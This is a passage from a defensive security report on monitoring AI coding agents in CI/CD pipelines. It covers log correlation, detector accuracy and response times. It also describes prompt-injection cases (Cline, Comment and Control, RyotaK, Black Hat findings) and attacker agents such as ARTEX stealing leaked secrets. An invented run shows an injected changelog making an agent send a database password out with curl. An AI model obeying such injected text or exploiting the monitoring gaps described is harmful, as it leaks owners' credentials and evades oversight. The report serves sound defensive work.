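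Each provider also sells a service that analyses activity in a customer's account and reports what looks suspicious. AWS has GuardDuty, Google has Security Command Center and Microsoft has Defender for Cloud. As of 2025, customers had to turn on the relevant features, and most cost extra.

All three can examine requests from an outside runner, because those requests reach the provider's servers. They can't necessarily see what happens on the runner itself. GuardDuty's runtime monitoring covers supported machines and containers in AWS, which could include a company's self-hosted runners but not those on GitHub's servers. Defender's sensor can run on a self-hosted machine outside Azure if the company installs it there.

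GuardDuty's S3 Protection feature can examine object reads without the customer paying for data-access logs, because it works from GuardDuty's own copy of CloudTrail's events. The 2025 list price was about $0.80 per million events, or $400 for the 500 million reads in the example. The customer gets GuardDuty's findings but not the underlying log entries, so after an alert the SOC may still not know everything the agent read. Google's detectors depend more on the customer's settings, and some work only with Data Access logs turned on.

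Many of these detectors compare an identity's current behaviour with its past behaviour. This suits an application that reads the same files every night from the same address. It suits a reviewing agent less well, because the agent reads test data in only some runs and its address keeps changing on GitHub's runners. GuardDuty can also detect when someone uses an AWS machine's credentials outside AWS. This is one of its most useful findings, but it doesn't apply to the invented job, because that job's runner was already outside AWS.

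Google went furthest in building detectors specifically for agents. In late 2025 it offered a preview of Agent Engine Threat Detection, which covers agents that customers host on Google's Agent Engine. Some of its detectors watch the agent's container for malicious programs, reverse shells (which give an outsider control of the machine) and similar signs of attack. Others use audit logs to detect when an agent's account probes its own permissions or copies data out of BigQuery. The service doesn't cover agents on GitHub runners, so only the general detectors check their requests to Google Cloud.

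Microsoft's most relevant feature is in Entra, which can mark a service principal as risky when its secret turns up in public code, though companies need a separate licence to see full details of these risks. Defender can also raise an alert when an unfamiliar application reads from a key vault.

Detection adds its own delay. AWS sent out new findings within about five minutes of producing them, and Google said its log-based detectors generally produced a finding less than 15 minutes after the log entry.

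### ARTEX: five minutes from search to theft

On 5 November, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reported that attackers were using ARTEX to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets, which work like passwords for programs. ARTEX is an open-source penetration-testing framework in which an operator sets a goal and AI agents plan and carry out the attack. The agents used the secrets to sign in as the applications and act inside the victims' organisations. They were the attackers' own agents, not hijacked pipeline agents, but the case is relevant because it gives a measured speed for an agent with a valid cloud credential.

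*AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the fullest account of the fastest case. It is written from the viewpoint of GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets. The agent found an application secret in public code and signed in to Entra as a service principal. Five minutes after the search began, it started taking data from an Azure key vault. One batch of requests to the vault failed because the agent had used the wrong API version, but the agent succeeded with the right version about 28 seconds later.

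Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that five minutes is the time for one observed case, not an average. Accounts agree on the timing but differ on the tool. GitGuardian attributes the intrusion to ARTEX, whereas Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says that Microsoft credited agentic software in general.

| Step | Record in the victim's logs | Default setting | Documented delay |
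|---|---|---|---|
| Agent searches public code | None | None available | None |
| Agent signs in | Entra service principal sign-in | On, but not exported | A few minutes |
| First vault requests fail | Key Vault log, with an error code | Off | Up to 10 minutes |
| Retry succeeds after 28 seconds | Key Vault log, with the secret's name | Off | Up to 10 minutes |

The victim's first record would have been the sign-in, so its SOC had less than five minutes before the theft started. Even with every log turned on and exported, the entries for the vault could have arrived after the agent had finished. At this speed, logging doesn't prevent the first theft, but the SOC can use the vault's log to list the secrets that the agent read. Without that log, the company has to replace every secret in the vault.

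An agent can find an exposed secret quickly. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) describes a controlled test in which GitGuardian gave an ARTEX build a simulated repository with nine planted credentials. In every run where the agent investigated, it started looking for secrets within 6 to 13 seconds and found eight of them, including an AWS key that the next commit had deleted. The model declined to use the credentials, so the test measured only discovery. The article also reports that GitGuardian and Microsoft advise revoking an exposed secret without waiting for signs of abuse, and both this test and the Microsoft case support that advice.

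Other intrusions left defenders more time. Help Net Security cites a case from Google in which attackers went from a compromised account to deep system access in 15 minutes. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes a campaign in which Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, took just under three hours to get from initial targeting to privileged access. The campaign produced more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, at up to 2,900 a minute. A log that arrives ten minutes late is still useful against a three-hour attack.

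These attacks are also noisy. Help Net Security reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said agentic attack tools "trade stealth for speed", but warned that later tools may not. Microsoft and GitGuardian suggest looking for one source that signs in as several service principals, or one application that requests tokens for several Azure services within a short time. Neither search would find the reviewing agent in the invented job, because it signs in only once and could copy a small bucket in a few dozen permitted requests.

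## Joining the records and raising an alert

A few dozen permitted requests to a storage bucket look like ordinary work in the cloud log, but they look suspicious if the agent log shows the agent reading an outside package's changelog and then starting to copy files that no test needs. An analyst can compare the two logs only if both contain something that identifies the same run.

### Identifiers that link the records

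No identifier appears in every record of a run. The platform's run identifier is the best one for joining the records, because it exists before the agent starts and the workflow can attach it to most other records, directly or through another identifier.

| Records | Link to the run | What the SOC has without the link |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's events | Run identifier, added as a label | A session number that matches nothing else |
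| Processes and connections on the runner | Run identifier, added by the sensor | A process tree with no pull request |
| Requests to GitHub | Hash of the job's token | A bot account that every workflow shares |
| Requests to AWS | Session name | A role that many runs use |

If one link is missing, the SOC can still reconstruct part of what happened. Without the session name, for example, an analyst can see that the agent ran an AWS command and that somebody with the review role read a file, but can't show that the command caused the read.

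A trace identifier can link records more precisely, down to a single tool call. Programs pass it to one another in the environment variable `TRACEPARENT`, which contains the IDs of the trace and the current span. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers* specifies this method for pipelines and command-line tools, and was a release candidate in April 2026.

Products support trace identifiers unevenly. Anthropic notes that interactive Claude Code sessions ignore trace identifiers passed in from outside, and that some events had none before version 2.1.212. According to GitLab's *W3C Trace Context (TRACEPARENT) Propagation to CI Jobs*, a plan for adding the feature, GitLab's trace export gave each pipeline a random trace number and never passed it to the jobs. Even a pipeline and its child pipeline looked unrelated. GitLab may have fixed this since. CloudTrail doesn't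 record trace identifiers, so the company needs the session name as well.

Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLogs*, collected 635,886 agent sessions from public repositories. For agents that GitHub hosts, the documented interface for agent tasks left out the workflow run, so the researchers had to use an undocumented one, which GitHub could change without notice. The task record also didn't identify the agent, but the user account attached to the workflow run did (for example, `copilot-swe-agent`).

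#### Clocks and field names

Each record needs the time of the event, so that an analyst can put the entries in order, and the time it reached the SIEM, which shows whether anybody could have acted on it. Sources also record time differently. CloudTrail records whole seconds, while a kernel sensor may count nanoseconds since the machine started, which its software must convert to clock time. If a runner's clock is two seconds fast, a command can appear to come after the cloud request it caused. A step at the start of the job can compare the runner's clock with a time server and record the difference.

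OpenTelemetry is developing shared field names for both pipelines and AI, and many security products accept the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, a common format for security events. Neither can supply an identifier that the original record lacked.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes an audit entry that would remove much of the need to join records. The entry for each tool call would identify the session, the agent's current plan, the credential used and the version of the policy that allowed the call. An investigator could then find which calls used a certain credential after the agent changed its plan. The entry is only a sample, but a company that builds its own agent could adopt it.

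#### Matching by time and address

Without a shared identifier, an analyst has to match records by time, network address and content. Suppose the company has 5,000 runs a day, each lasting four minutes. About 14 are in progress at any moment if they are spread evenly over 24 hours, or about 42 if they are spread over eight working hours. Matching by time alone leaves that many candidates, and on GitHub-hosted runners the address may not narrow them down much.

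Distinctive content helps more. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) considers an authority that can observe an agent's behaviour and a model vendor that can see only the agent's model calls. The authority sends the vendor some content and a narrow time window, and the vendor searches its logs for a matching call. A SOC can do something similar with an unusual filename or the text of a comment, though it should mark the match as an inference.

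Comparing two records of the same activity can also reveal tampering. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, says that a tool call that appears in the logs but not in the session transcript can suggest that somebody altered the transcript. In a pipeline, an analyst should first rule out the possibility that the agent program never sent a batch of events.

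### Two runs of the reviewing agent

Every entry in the next two tables is invented. We assume that the company has turned on full command logging, a kernel sensor, GitHub's streaming of API requests, and CloudTrail with an export to the SIEM. We also assume delays of five seconds for the agent and the runner, one minute for GitHub and five minutes for AWS.

In run 9123456702, the agent reviews a change to the code that handles orders, and the tests need sample data.

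| Time | Source | Entry | Link to the run | Reaches the SIEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:02 | Code platform | Run starts for a pull request | Run identifier | 10:01:02 |
| 10:00:09 | Runner | First step reports the hash of the job's token | Run identifier | 10:00:14 |
| 10:00:15 | Agent | Prompt of 2,900 characters | Run label | 10:00:20 |
| 10:00:41 | Agent | Permission check accepts `npm test` | Run label | 10:00:46 |
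| 10:00:42 | Runner | Shell starts npm, which starts the tests | Run label | 10:00:47 |
| 10:00:50 | Cloud | Job exchanges its identity token for the review role | Session name | 10:05:50 |
| 10:00:52 | Cloud | `GetObject` for `orders-test.csv` | Session name | 10:05:52 |
| 10:01:49 | Agent | `npm test` succeeds after 68 seconds | Run label | 10:01:54 |
| 10:02:30 | Code platform | API request adds a comment | Token hash | 10:03:30 |
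| 10:02:41 | Code platform | Run completes | Run identifier | 10:03:41 |

Together, the records show that the agent ran the tests, the tests needed the file, and the role permitted the read. The cloud entries that complete this account arrive more than three minutes after the run ends.

Before the next run, somebody widens the review role so that it can also read the orders database password. That run, 9123456789, is for a pull request that updates a package whose changelog contains an injected instruction.

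| Time | Source | Entry | Link to the run | Reaches the SIEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:20:02 | Code platform | Run starts for a pull request | Run identifier | 10:21:02 |
| 10:20:09 | Runner | First step reports the hash of the job's token | Run identifier | 10:20:14 |
| 10:20:15 | Agent | Prompt of 2,900 characters | Run label | 10:20:20 |
| 10:20:48 | Agent | Agent reads the package's changelog | Run label | 10:20:53 |
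| **10:21:04** | **Agent** | **Permission check accepts a command that fetches the password and sends it out with `curl`: first entry at which the SOC could know** | **Run label** | **10:21:09** |
| 10:21:05 | Runner | Shell starts `aws` and `curl` | Run label | 10:21:10 |
| 10:21:06 | Cloud | Job exchanges its identity token for the review role | Session name | 10:26:06 |
| 10:21:07 | Cloud | `GetSecretValue` for `orders-db` succeeds | Session name | 10:26:07 |
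| 10:21:08 | Runner | `curl` connects to 203.0.113.40 | Run label | 10:21:13 |
| 10:40:00 | Cloud | Database accepts the password from an unfamiliar address | None | 10:45:00 |

The first four entries could come from any code review. The fifth shows the attack, because a code review never needs the database password, but that entry reaches the SIEM one second after `curl` has connected to the attacker's server. Even with every record turned on, the SOC learns of this theft too late to prevent it.

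With fewer records, the SOC learns of the theft later still. If the agent's log omits full commands, the sensor's record of the `aws` command line arrives at 10:21:10, only a second later. Without the sensor, the next clear evidence is the cloud entry at 10:26:07. The run ended at about 10:23, and by the time that entry arrives the platform has deleted the runner. If the company hasn't set the session name either, the analyst knows that the review role read a password but not which of dozens of runs did it. And if nobody exports CloudTrail, the SOC depends on the database's own log, about 24 minutes after the theft.

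### Rules, baselines and models

Somebody or something still has to pick the fifth entry out of all the others.

A fixed rule raises an alert when a record meets conditions an analyst wrote in advance. For the reviewing agent, one useful rule would match any request for a secret by the review role. Another would match any use of a credential outside its run, such as a request with the job's token hash after the job has ended. The SIEM can apply the second rule only if it has joined the token hash to the run and knows when the run finished.

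A rule that flags text that looks like a secret in a pull-request comment is easier to set up but less reliable because, like masking, it can match harmless strings and will miss encoded secrets.

A rule can require two events in the same session before it raises an alert. Levine and colleagues describe one that Datadog used, which required both a prompt flagged for attempted data theft and sensitive output from a tool. They limited the rule to credentials and certain personal data, because ordinary email addresses appear in routine work. An alert showed a possible route for the data to leave, but responders still needed a record of it leaving to establish a theft.

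#### Comparing a run with earlier runs

A baseline describes what an agent normally does, and the detector reports departures from it. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds baselines from the order in which agents call their tools. It sorts the tools into levels, splits past runs into short recurring sequences, and uses a language model to summarise the conditions under which each sequence makes sense. It then checks whether a new run follows the known order and, if so, whether its content fits those conditions.

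TraceAegis was tested on simulated agents for clinic appointments and company purchasing. On the clinic agent, the DeepSeek-V3 model found 77.7% of abnormal runs when it read the traces on its own and 96.3% as part of TraceAegis. In a technology company's internal attack exercise, TraceAegis found 132 of 140 planted anomalies in a vulnerability-detection agent.

Those agents follow fairly fixed procedures, so the method may work less well on a reviewing agent that can run whatever tests seem useful. The order of tools is also less informative for a coding agent, because a harmless test and a theft can both appear as one call to the shell. In the sessions that Richards and colleagues collected, 37.4% of tool calls were shell interactions. A baseline for such an agent should include commands, domains and cloud requests as well as tool order.

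TraceAegis never discards a learned relation between tools, so if a hijacked run got into the training data, its behaviour could count as normal indefinitely. If a company changes the agent's model or instructions, though, harmless runs may depart from the baseline. Levine and colleagues treat such departures as leads to investigate, which seems right.

#### Models that read the trace

A language model can flag a password as unrelated to a code review even if nobody has written a rule about passwords. The published results are mixed, and one is poor. *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on security material and 35,026 synthetic traces. The model scored 74.3% on a multiple-choice security test. When given 30 workflow traces, half of them malicious, it labelled 9 of the 15 attacks malicious, but also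 10 of the 15 harmless traces. It labelled the other 11 traces suspicious and none harmless.

One of the harmless traces recorded a pipeline that copied a repository, ran tests, built the software and deployed it to a trial environment. The model classified this as privilege escalation. Del Rosario attributes the error to the training data, about 90% of which concerned attacks. Thirty traces are too few to measure accuracy precisely, but a SOC that monitors pipelines cannot use a model that flags ordinary ones as suspicious.

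Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained smaller classifiers on sessions labelled as attacked or harmless and measured them by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attacked session above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier given only the tool's name, a hash of its arguments and the length of its response reached 0.64, while the best classifier given the text of arguments and responses reached 0.975. Claude Code's default export resembles the first set of data, so a SOC that keeps the defaults gives this kind of detector very little information.

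Zavrak also found that the way a detector is tested can make it look better than it is. When the same tasks appeared in both training and test data, the weak classifier scored 0.898 because it had learned to recognise the tasks. Attacks that changed only a tool's input were hard to find even with full text, and in one test a classifier caught 36.8% of them. All of his classifiers examine a session after it has ended, so a SOC could use them to identify which credentials to replace, but not to stop the run.

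After an alert, the analyst still has to find the cause. *AgentTracer* (2026) traces an anomalous tool call back through the agent's log to the text that introduced the instruction, by looking for calls that depart from the user's task. This works only if the log includes tool output.

### Checking changes to the pipeline

Some detectors look at a proposed change instead of a run. *CI/CD pipeline abuse* (Ayenson, 2026) describes one from Elastic, a SIEM vendor. The detector examines suspicious workflow changes before the changed pipeline reaches production, and works on GitHub, GitLab and Azure DevOps.

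When somebody opens a pull request or pushes to a protected branch, the detector collects changes to workflow files, build scripts, package lists and developer settings. It searches them for more than 50 patterns, such as a reference to a secret or a command that encodes data twice. It then sends the matches, the changes and information about the author to Claude, which returns a verdict with a severity and reasons. The detector can post an alert, block the pull request or send the verdict and the address of the run to a SIEM.

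Elastic tested the patterns on 19 malicious changes and four harmless ones. Four harmless changes are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, and Ayenson doesn't give one. Help Net Security's *Open-source CI/CD abuse detector guards against stolen credential attacks* reports that Elastic calls the software a prototype with limited support.

The detector also may not reach its verdict "before execution". On GitHub, an ordinary pull request can start its own workflows, including ones it has just changed, at the same time as the detector, so the malicious step may finish first unless the company requires approval for those runs. The detector is also a pipeline agent that reads text from strangers, so it needs tight permissions too. It wouldn't necessarily catch the attack in run 9123456789, because the workflow file was unchanged and the instruction was in a changelog.

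Datadog reviews all its code changes with a language model. Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues report in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* that an early version raised false alarms on more than 10% of pull requests. They reduced this to 0.03%, mainly by adding labelled examples, rewriting the prompt and excluding known safe patterns. At Datadog's nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, that rate would produce about three false alarms. Datadog sells the tool, and the test set of hundreds of pull requests is too small to measure a rate of 0.03%. The figure may come from the months when the security team checked every alert by hand. It is still the most encouraging figure here, though reaching it took six months of work on one company's own code.

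### How many alerts would be true

Suppose the company has 5,000 runs a day, 1 in 10,000 runs is hijacked, and a detector catches 95% of hijacked runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones.

| | Runs a day | Alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| Harmless | 4,999.5 | 50.0 |

Of about 50.5 alerts a day, an average of 0.475 (0.94%) are true. If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, analysts spend more than 12 hours a day to find one hijacked run roughly every two days. They would probably stop reading the alerts carefully well before the workload reached that level.

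For half the alerts to be true, false alarms must match true alerts at 0.475 a day. Across 4,999.5 harmless runs a day, that is a false-alarm rate of 0.0095%, or about 1 in 10,500. This rate depends heavily on how common hijacking is, which nobody knows. If only one run a year were hijacked, the detector could raise only one false alarm in about 1.9 million runs for half its alerts to be true.

These rates apply to whole runs. Richards and colleagues counted an average of 45.6 tool calls per session. A detector that judges each call separately would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 480,000 calls to limit false alarms to 1 in 10,500 runs.

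| Detector | Attacks caught | False-alarm rate | False alarms per 5,000 harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zavrak, best classifier on the main data set | 92.7% | 7.1% | 355 |
| Zavrak, random forest on a harder data set | 61.3% | 21.1% | 1,055 |
| Liu and colleagues, TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | 96.3% | About 3.3% (calculated) | 165 |
| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 alone | 77.7% | About 5% (calculated) | 250 |
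| Del Rosario | 60% | 66.7% | 3,330 |
| Lamb and colleagues, code changes only | At least 87% (calculated) | 0.03% | 1 or 2 |

The calculated values come from the precision, recall and accuracy that the papers report. The tests used different data, so the table can't be used to rank the methods, but every detector that reads runs has a false-positive rate at least 300 times the rate of 1 in 10,500. In TraceAegis's own test, 97% of alerts were true because half the runs were abnormal. If Datadog's rate held for runs, a little over a fifth of alerts would be true.

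A second check can close much of the gap. If it removed 99% of the 50 false alarms and kept every true alert, nearly half of the remaining alerts would be true. Elastic recommends using ordinary code for false alarms that analysts already understand, and a language model only for alerts where the data is ambiguous. Two checks that read the same log may make the same mistakes, so the second works better if it uses a different source. For example, a centre could hold an alert based on the agent's command until the sensor confirms a connection to an unfamiliar server.

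Rules about events that should never happen are best suited to alerts that wake somebody up. For example, a job's token has no legitimate use after the job ends, and the reviewing agent has no reason to request a database password. Before turning on such a rule, the SOC can test it on a month of stored records, about 150,000 runs at this company, and count the false alarms. Baselines and models are more useful for ranking runs for an analyst to review later.

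### Responding during a run

The SOC can cancel the run, revoke its credentials, isolate the runner and preserve evidence. The times below are estimates for a team that has prepared each step, except for GitHub's cancellation limits, which come from its 2025 documentation.

| Response | Time needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the run | About 10 seconds for most steps, at most 5 minutes | GitHub deletes a hosted runner afterwards |
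| Block the cloud session | Seconds to a few minutes | The rule has to identify the session |
| Replace a stolen password or key | Minutes if automated, otherwise hours | Other programs may depend on it |
| Isolate the runner | Seconds on a self-hosted machine | The SOC can't usually do this on a GitHub-hosted one |
| Preserve evidence | Seconds for streamed records, minutes for a disk copy | The runner must still exist |

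When somebody cancels a run, GitHub sends the current process a stop signal, waits 7.5 seconds, sends a stronger signal, waits another 2.5 seconds and then kills it. The agent program can use that time to send its last events. Steps that the workflow marks to always run will still run, which allows a final upload of logs but also gives an attacker who can edit the workflow a few more minutes. The job's repository token expires when the job ends, so nobody has to revoke it separately.

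AWS doesn't let a customer delete a single temporary credential. An administrator can instead give the role a rule that denies every session issued before a certain time, but this also interrupts harmless runs. If each run has its own session name, the rule can block only the hijacked run.

The order of these steps depends on the runner. On a self-hosted machine, the SOC should cut the network connection, then copy the memory and disk, then cancel the run. On a GitHub-hosted runner, it can't count on copying anything before the machine disappears, so it should cancel the run at once and rely on the records already sent off the machine.

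Only an automated response is fast enough to affect a four-minute run, but it will sometimes act on false alarms. With the 1% false-alarm rate in the example, automatic cancellation would stop about 50 harmless reviews a day. Developers could restart them, which is annoying but takes little effort. Automatically replacing the database password 50 times a day would do more damage than most attacks, so that step needs stronger evidence or a person's approval.

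In run 9123456789, the password leaves before the alert arrives, so cancelling the run is too late to stop the theft. A firewall that blocked unfamiliar servers could have stopped the connection, and a narrower role would have prevented the request for the password from succeeding. The attacker doesn't use the password until 10:40, so an analyst who reads the alert at 10:21:09 has almost 19 minutes to replace the password.

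## Incidents: what was recorded and who noticed first

In late January 2026, an attacker apparently hijacked the AI agent in the pipeline of Cline, an open-source coding agent, and went on to steal a publishing token. On 17 February, somebody used the token to release an unauthorised version of Cline. The maintainers had about 20 days to replace the token, whereas the company in the invented theft has almost 19 minutes to replace a stolen password. People outside the company behind Cline found most of the evidence.

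### The Cline compromise

From 21 December 2025, a workflow started Claude Code whenever somebody opened an issue on Cline's public GitHub repository, and Claude analysed the issue and responded. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), any GitHub user could start the workflow, and the agent could run shell commands. Its repository token could read the code and write to issues but couldn't push code. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the weakness, adds in *Clinejection* (2026) that the only other secret directly exposed in the job was the Anthropic API key.

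The triage job shared a cache, a store of files that later runs can reuse, with the workflow that published Cline's nightly releases. Anyone who controlled the triage job could plant files in the cache for the nightly run to execute, and the nightly run held the tokens for publishing on npm and on two marketplaces for code-editor extensions. A SOC that had listed only the agent's own credentials would have missed this route and concluded that the agent could do little harm.

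| Date in 2026 | Event | Record | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Adnan Khan reports the weakness | GitHub's private reporting form, and an email | Cline acted on 9 February |
| 28 January | An attacker opens an issue containing an injected instruction and closes it about five minutes later | Public archive of GitHub events | Michael Bargury, about three weeks later |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release runs fail in an unusual way | Public run logs | Adnan Khan, by 9 February |
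| 10 February | An anonymous email claims that stolen publishing tokens still work | The email, which Adnan Khan forwards to Cline | Adnan Khan, the same day |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Somebody publishes version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program | npm's release data | Adnan Khan reported it first, by one account |
| 17 February, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, and withdraws the other minutes later | npm's release data | Cline |

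The issue of 28 January no longer exists on GitHub. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered it from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub events. He concluded that the attacker had found Adnan Khan's public test repository and copied the technique before Khan published it. Bargury also suspects the attacker was hunting for bug bounties, because the same account had tested a New Relic repository a day earlier.

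The hijacked agent probably led to the token's theft. Bargury is confident of the link. Adnan Khan calls the triage workflow the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it. Rizwan describes how such an attack would work but cites no record of the agent's run. The log of the triage run on 28 January would probably settle the question, but none of the three accounts quotes it.

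That log could also have given Cline an early warning. The issue contained an instruction for Claude to install a software package, which an agent that triages issues has little reason to do. If Cline had exported the agent's full commands and set up an alert for package installations, it could have been alerted within about a minute. The nightly workflow ran at about 2 a.m. UTC, and the attacker opened the issue shortly before 4 a.m., so Cline would have had about 22 hours to clear the cache before the next nightly run.

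At most one stage of this attack depended on a decision by an AI agent, which ran a command that a stranger had put in an issue. Planting files in a cache, stealing secrets from a release job and publishing with a stolen token are ordinary pipeline abuse that attackers have also used against pipelines with no agent. A SOC that had only a complete record of the agent's tool calls would have seen the first stage and missed the rest.

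#### The token that stayed active

Within 30 minutes of Adnan Khan's post on 9 February, Cline removed the vulnerable workflows and began to replace its credentials. It replaced the two marketplace tokens but deleted the wrong npm token. Rizwan explains that the team checked its work on an npm management page, which showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one.

The anonymous email arrived the next day. On 11 February, Cline told Adnan Khan that it had replaced all its publishing credentials and that nobody could use the old ones. It had also compared all 41 npm versions from the period with its source code and found nothing unauthorised. The comparison was sound but covered only past releases, so it couldn't show whether somebody still held a working token. After replacing a credential, Cline now tests whether the old one still works.

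Rizwan doesn't say who told Cline about the unauthorised release, or when during the eight hours the team found out. Plate (2026), of the security company Endor Labs, credits Adnan Khan with the first report and says Endor Labs' package monitoring also detected the release. Plate inferred from npm's data that the attacker used a long-lived token and bypassed the project's trusted publishing process.

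Cline could have automated this check. Every legitimate release should match a release run in the pipeline, and version 2.3.0 had none. After the attack, Cline compared releases with pipeline runs for the versions it had published on the editor marketplaces since 21 December. An automated rule that did the same for each new npm version could have raised an alert within minutes of publication, without any record from the agent.

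The unauthorised version did little damage. It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, and left Cline's own program unchanged. Cline now publishes to npm only through OIDC, with signed provenance for each version, and has removed the triage agent.

### HackerBot-Claw and Trivy

An AI agent can also be the attacker, as with ARTEX. In late February, an autonomous bot called HackerBot-Claw looked for misconfigured GitHub Actions workflows in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Datadog, CNCF projects and others, according to The Hacker News (2026). A pipeline can have such weaknesses even if it contains no agent. A SOC sees the same records of such an attack whether a person or a bot opens the pull request, though a bot can try many more repositories.

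One target did have a pipeline agent, a Claude-based reviewer. HackerBot-Claw changed a configuration file to try to inject instructions into the reviewer, but Claude recognised the attempt and refused. The Hacker News doesn't report who noticed the refusal, how soon or from which record. A refusal like this can warn a SOC that the attacker may try the same repository's other workflows, but only if the transcript or the reviewer's comment reaches an analyst.

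The compromise of Trivy, an open-source vulnerability scanner, was part of the same campaign. It also looks like ordinary pipeline abuse, and no pipeline agent is among the known causes. Like Cline, Trivy is a tool that other companies run, so an attack on its pipeline can reach those companies' pipelines.

### Demonstrations by researchers

Researchers have shown several more ways to make a pipeline agent act against its owner. Their tests show which records such a theft would leave, but not how long detection would take, because no SOC was monitoring.

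#### Comment and Control

In April 2026, security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published an attack they called "Comment and Control". They placed instructions in pull-request titles, issues and comments, and got agents from three vendors to disclose credentials. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* gives the main details.

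| Agent | Task | What leaked | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Checks code changes for security problems | Credentials, in a security finding or the run's log | Rated it critical, paid $100, blocked one tool |
| Gemini CLI Action | Routine coding tasks | A full API key | Paid $1,337, added warnings to the agent's instructions |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Works on issues that a developer assigns to it | Secrets found on the runner | Paid $500, called it a known architectural limitation |

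Guan says that all three leaks went out through GitHub itself, so the stolen key is recorded in a comment, a finding or a log, where both an analyst and the attacker can read it. A proxy would log this traffic as permitted, so a SOC would have to search the text that agents post as soon as it appears and revoke any credential it finds.

According to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, GitHub doesn't by default give secrets to pull requests from forks, which are outsiders' copies of a repository. To carry out the attack, an outsider therefore needs a workflow that starts another way, such as on a new issue, or one whose author has made secrets available. The Copilot attack also required a developer to assign the attacker's issue to the agent.

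The vendors' fixes were narrow. Guan told SecurityWeek that Anthropic had blocked one command and that the method still worked in principle, although he hadn't tried to fully bypass the fix. Google wrote new instructions but didn't change Gemini's tools. A company that runs either agent should limit the credentials in the job, because a similar attack could succeed.

#### RyotaK and the Claude Code action

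The Claude Code action runs Claude Code inside GitHub workflows. By default, only people with write access to a repository can start it. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes how an outsider could get past this check because the action trusted any GitHub App. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, reported the flaw on 12 January, and Anthropic fixed it on 16 January. Further fixes followed between February and April.

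The agent in his main example triaged issues in Anthropic's own repositories. An injected instruction made it copy environment variables into the issue, including the two values that a job uses to request an identity token. An attacker could use those values to get a token from GitHub, then exchange it with Anthropic's servers for write access to the repository's code.

This attack would be hard to attribute. The edited issue would be on GitHub, but the exchange would be recorded on Anthropic's servers and not in the victim's cloud logs. The resulting token belongs to the Claude GitHub App, so a malicious change made with it could look like the agent's normal work. The best evidence for a SOC would be a code change by an agent meant only to label issues, or any use of the App's token after the run has ended.

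RyotaK demonstrated the attack only in his own test repositories. The Hacker News found no public sign that anyone had used this exact route against a real target, though attackers did exploit related misconfigurations. One was in Anthropic's example workflow, which many projects had copied and which let anyone start the agent. Cline's workflow used the same setting.

Anthropic's action used to post a summary of the agent's work on the run's page, which anyone could read if the repository was public. RyotaK showed that an attacker could make the agent include a token in the summary. Anthropic turned the summary off by default, which closed the leak but also removed a convenient record for defenders. A SOC that relied on it needs to export the agent's commands instead.

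Anthropic also decided to remove environment variables from the programs that Claude Code starts. In the invented job, the malicious test helper that steals the model API key might then no longer find the key in its own memory. It would have to open another process's environment, and a kernel sensor can record that. A company should check that its version and settings remove the key, since RyotaK says he has reported about 50 ways around Claude Code's permission system.

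Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 for severity and paid RyotaK $4,800 in total. In June, Microsoft (2026) described a separate weakness in the same action that an attacker could use to direct the agent's file-reading tool to sensitive files on the runner. The tool reads files without running a shell command, so a rule that examines only shell commands would miss this access.

#### The Black Hat findings

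At the Black Hat conference in August, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. He tested each agent in its vendor's own repository with the default settings. The vendors therefore couldn't blame a customer's configuration, as Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*.

Meged found three flaws in the Claude Code action, each after Anthropic had fixed the one before. The first let an attacker run any command on the runner. The other two used tools or destinations that Claude Code had approved in advance, so they triggered no permission request. For a SOC, an "accepted" entry in the agent's log is therefore weak evidence that an action was harmless.

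Google had tried to keep secrets out of the programs that Gemini CLI starts, but a child process could still read the secrets from its parent. A kernel sensor can record that read. Google rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity and redesigned how the agent decides what to trust in unattended runs.

The Codex workflow ran the agent twice in the same workspace, with more privileges the second time. An attacker could use the first run to change AGENTS.md, the file of standing instructions, which the second run then followed. An analyst who looked only at the second run would see an agent following its normal instruction file, and would need a record of which process had written the file and when to find the cause. OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs.

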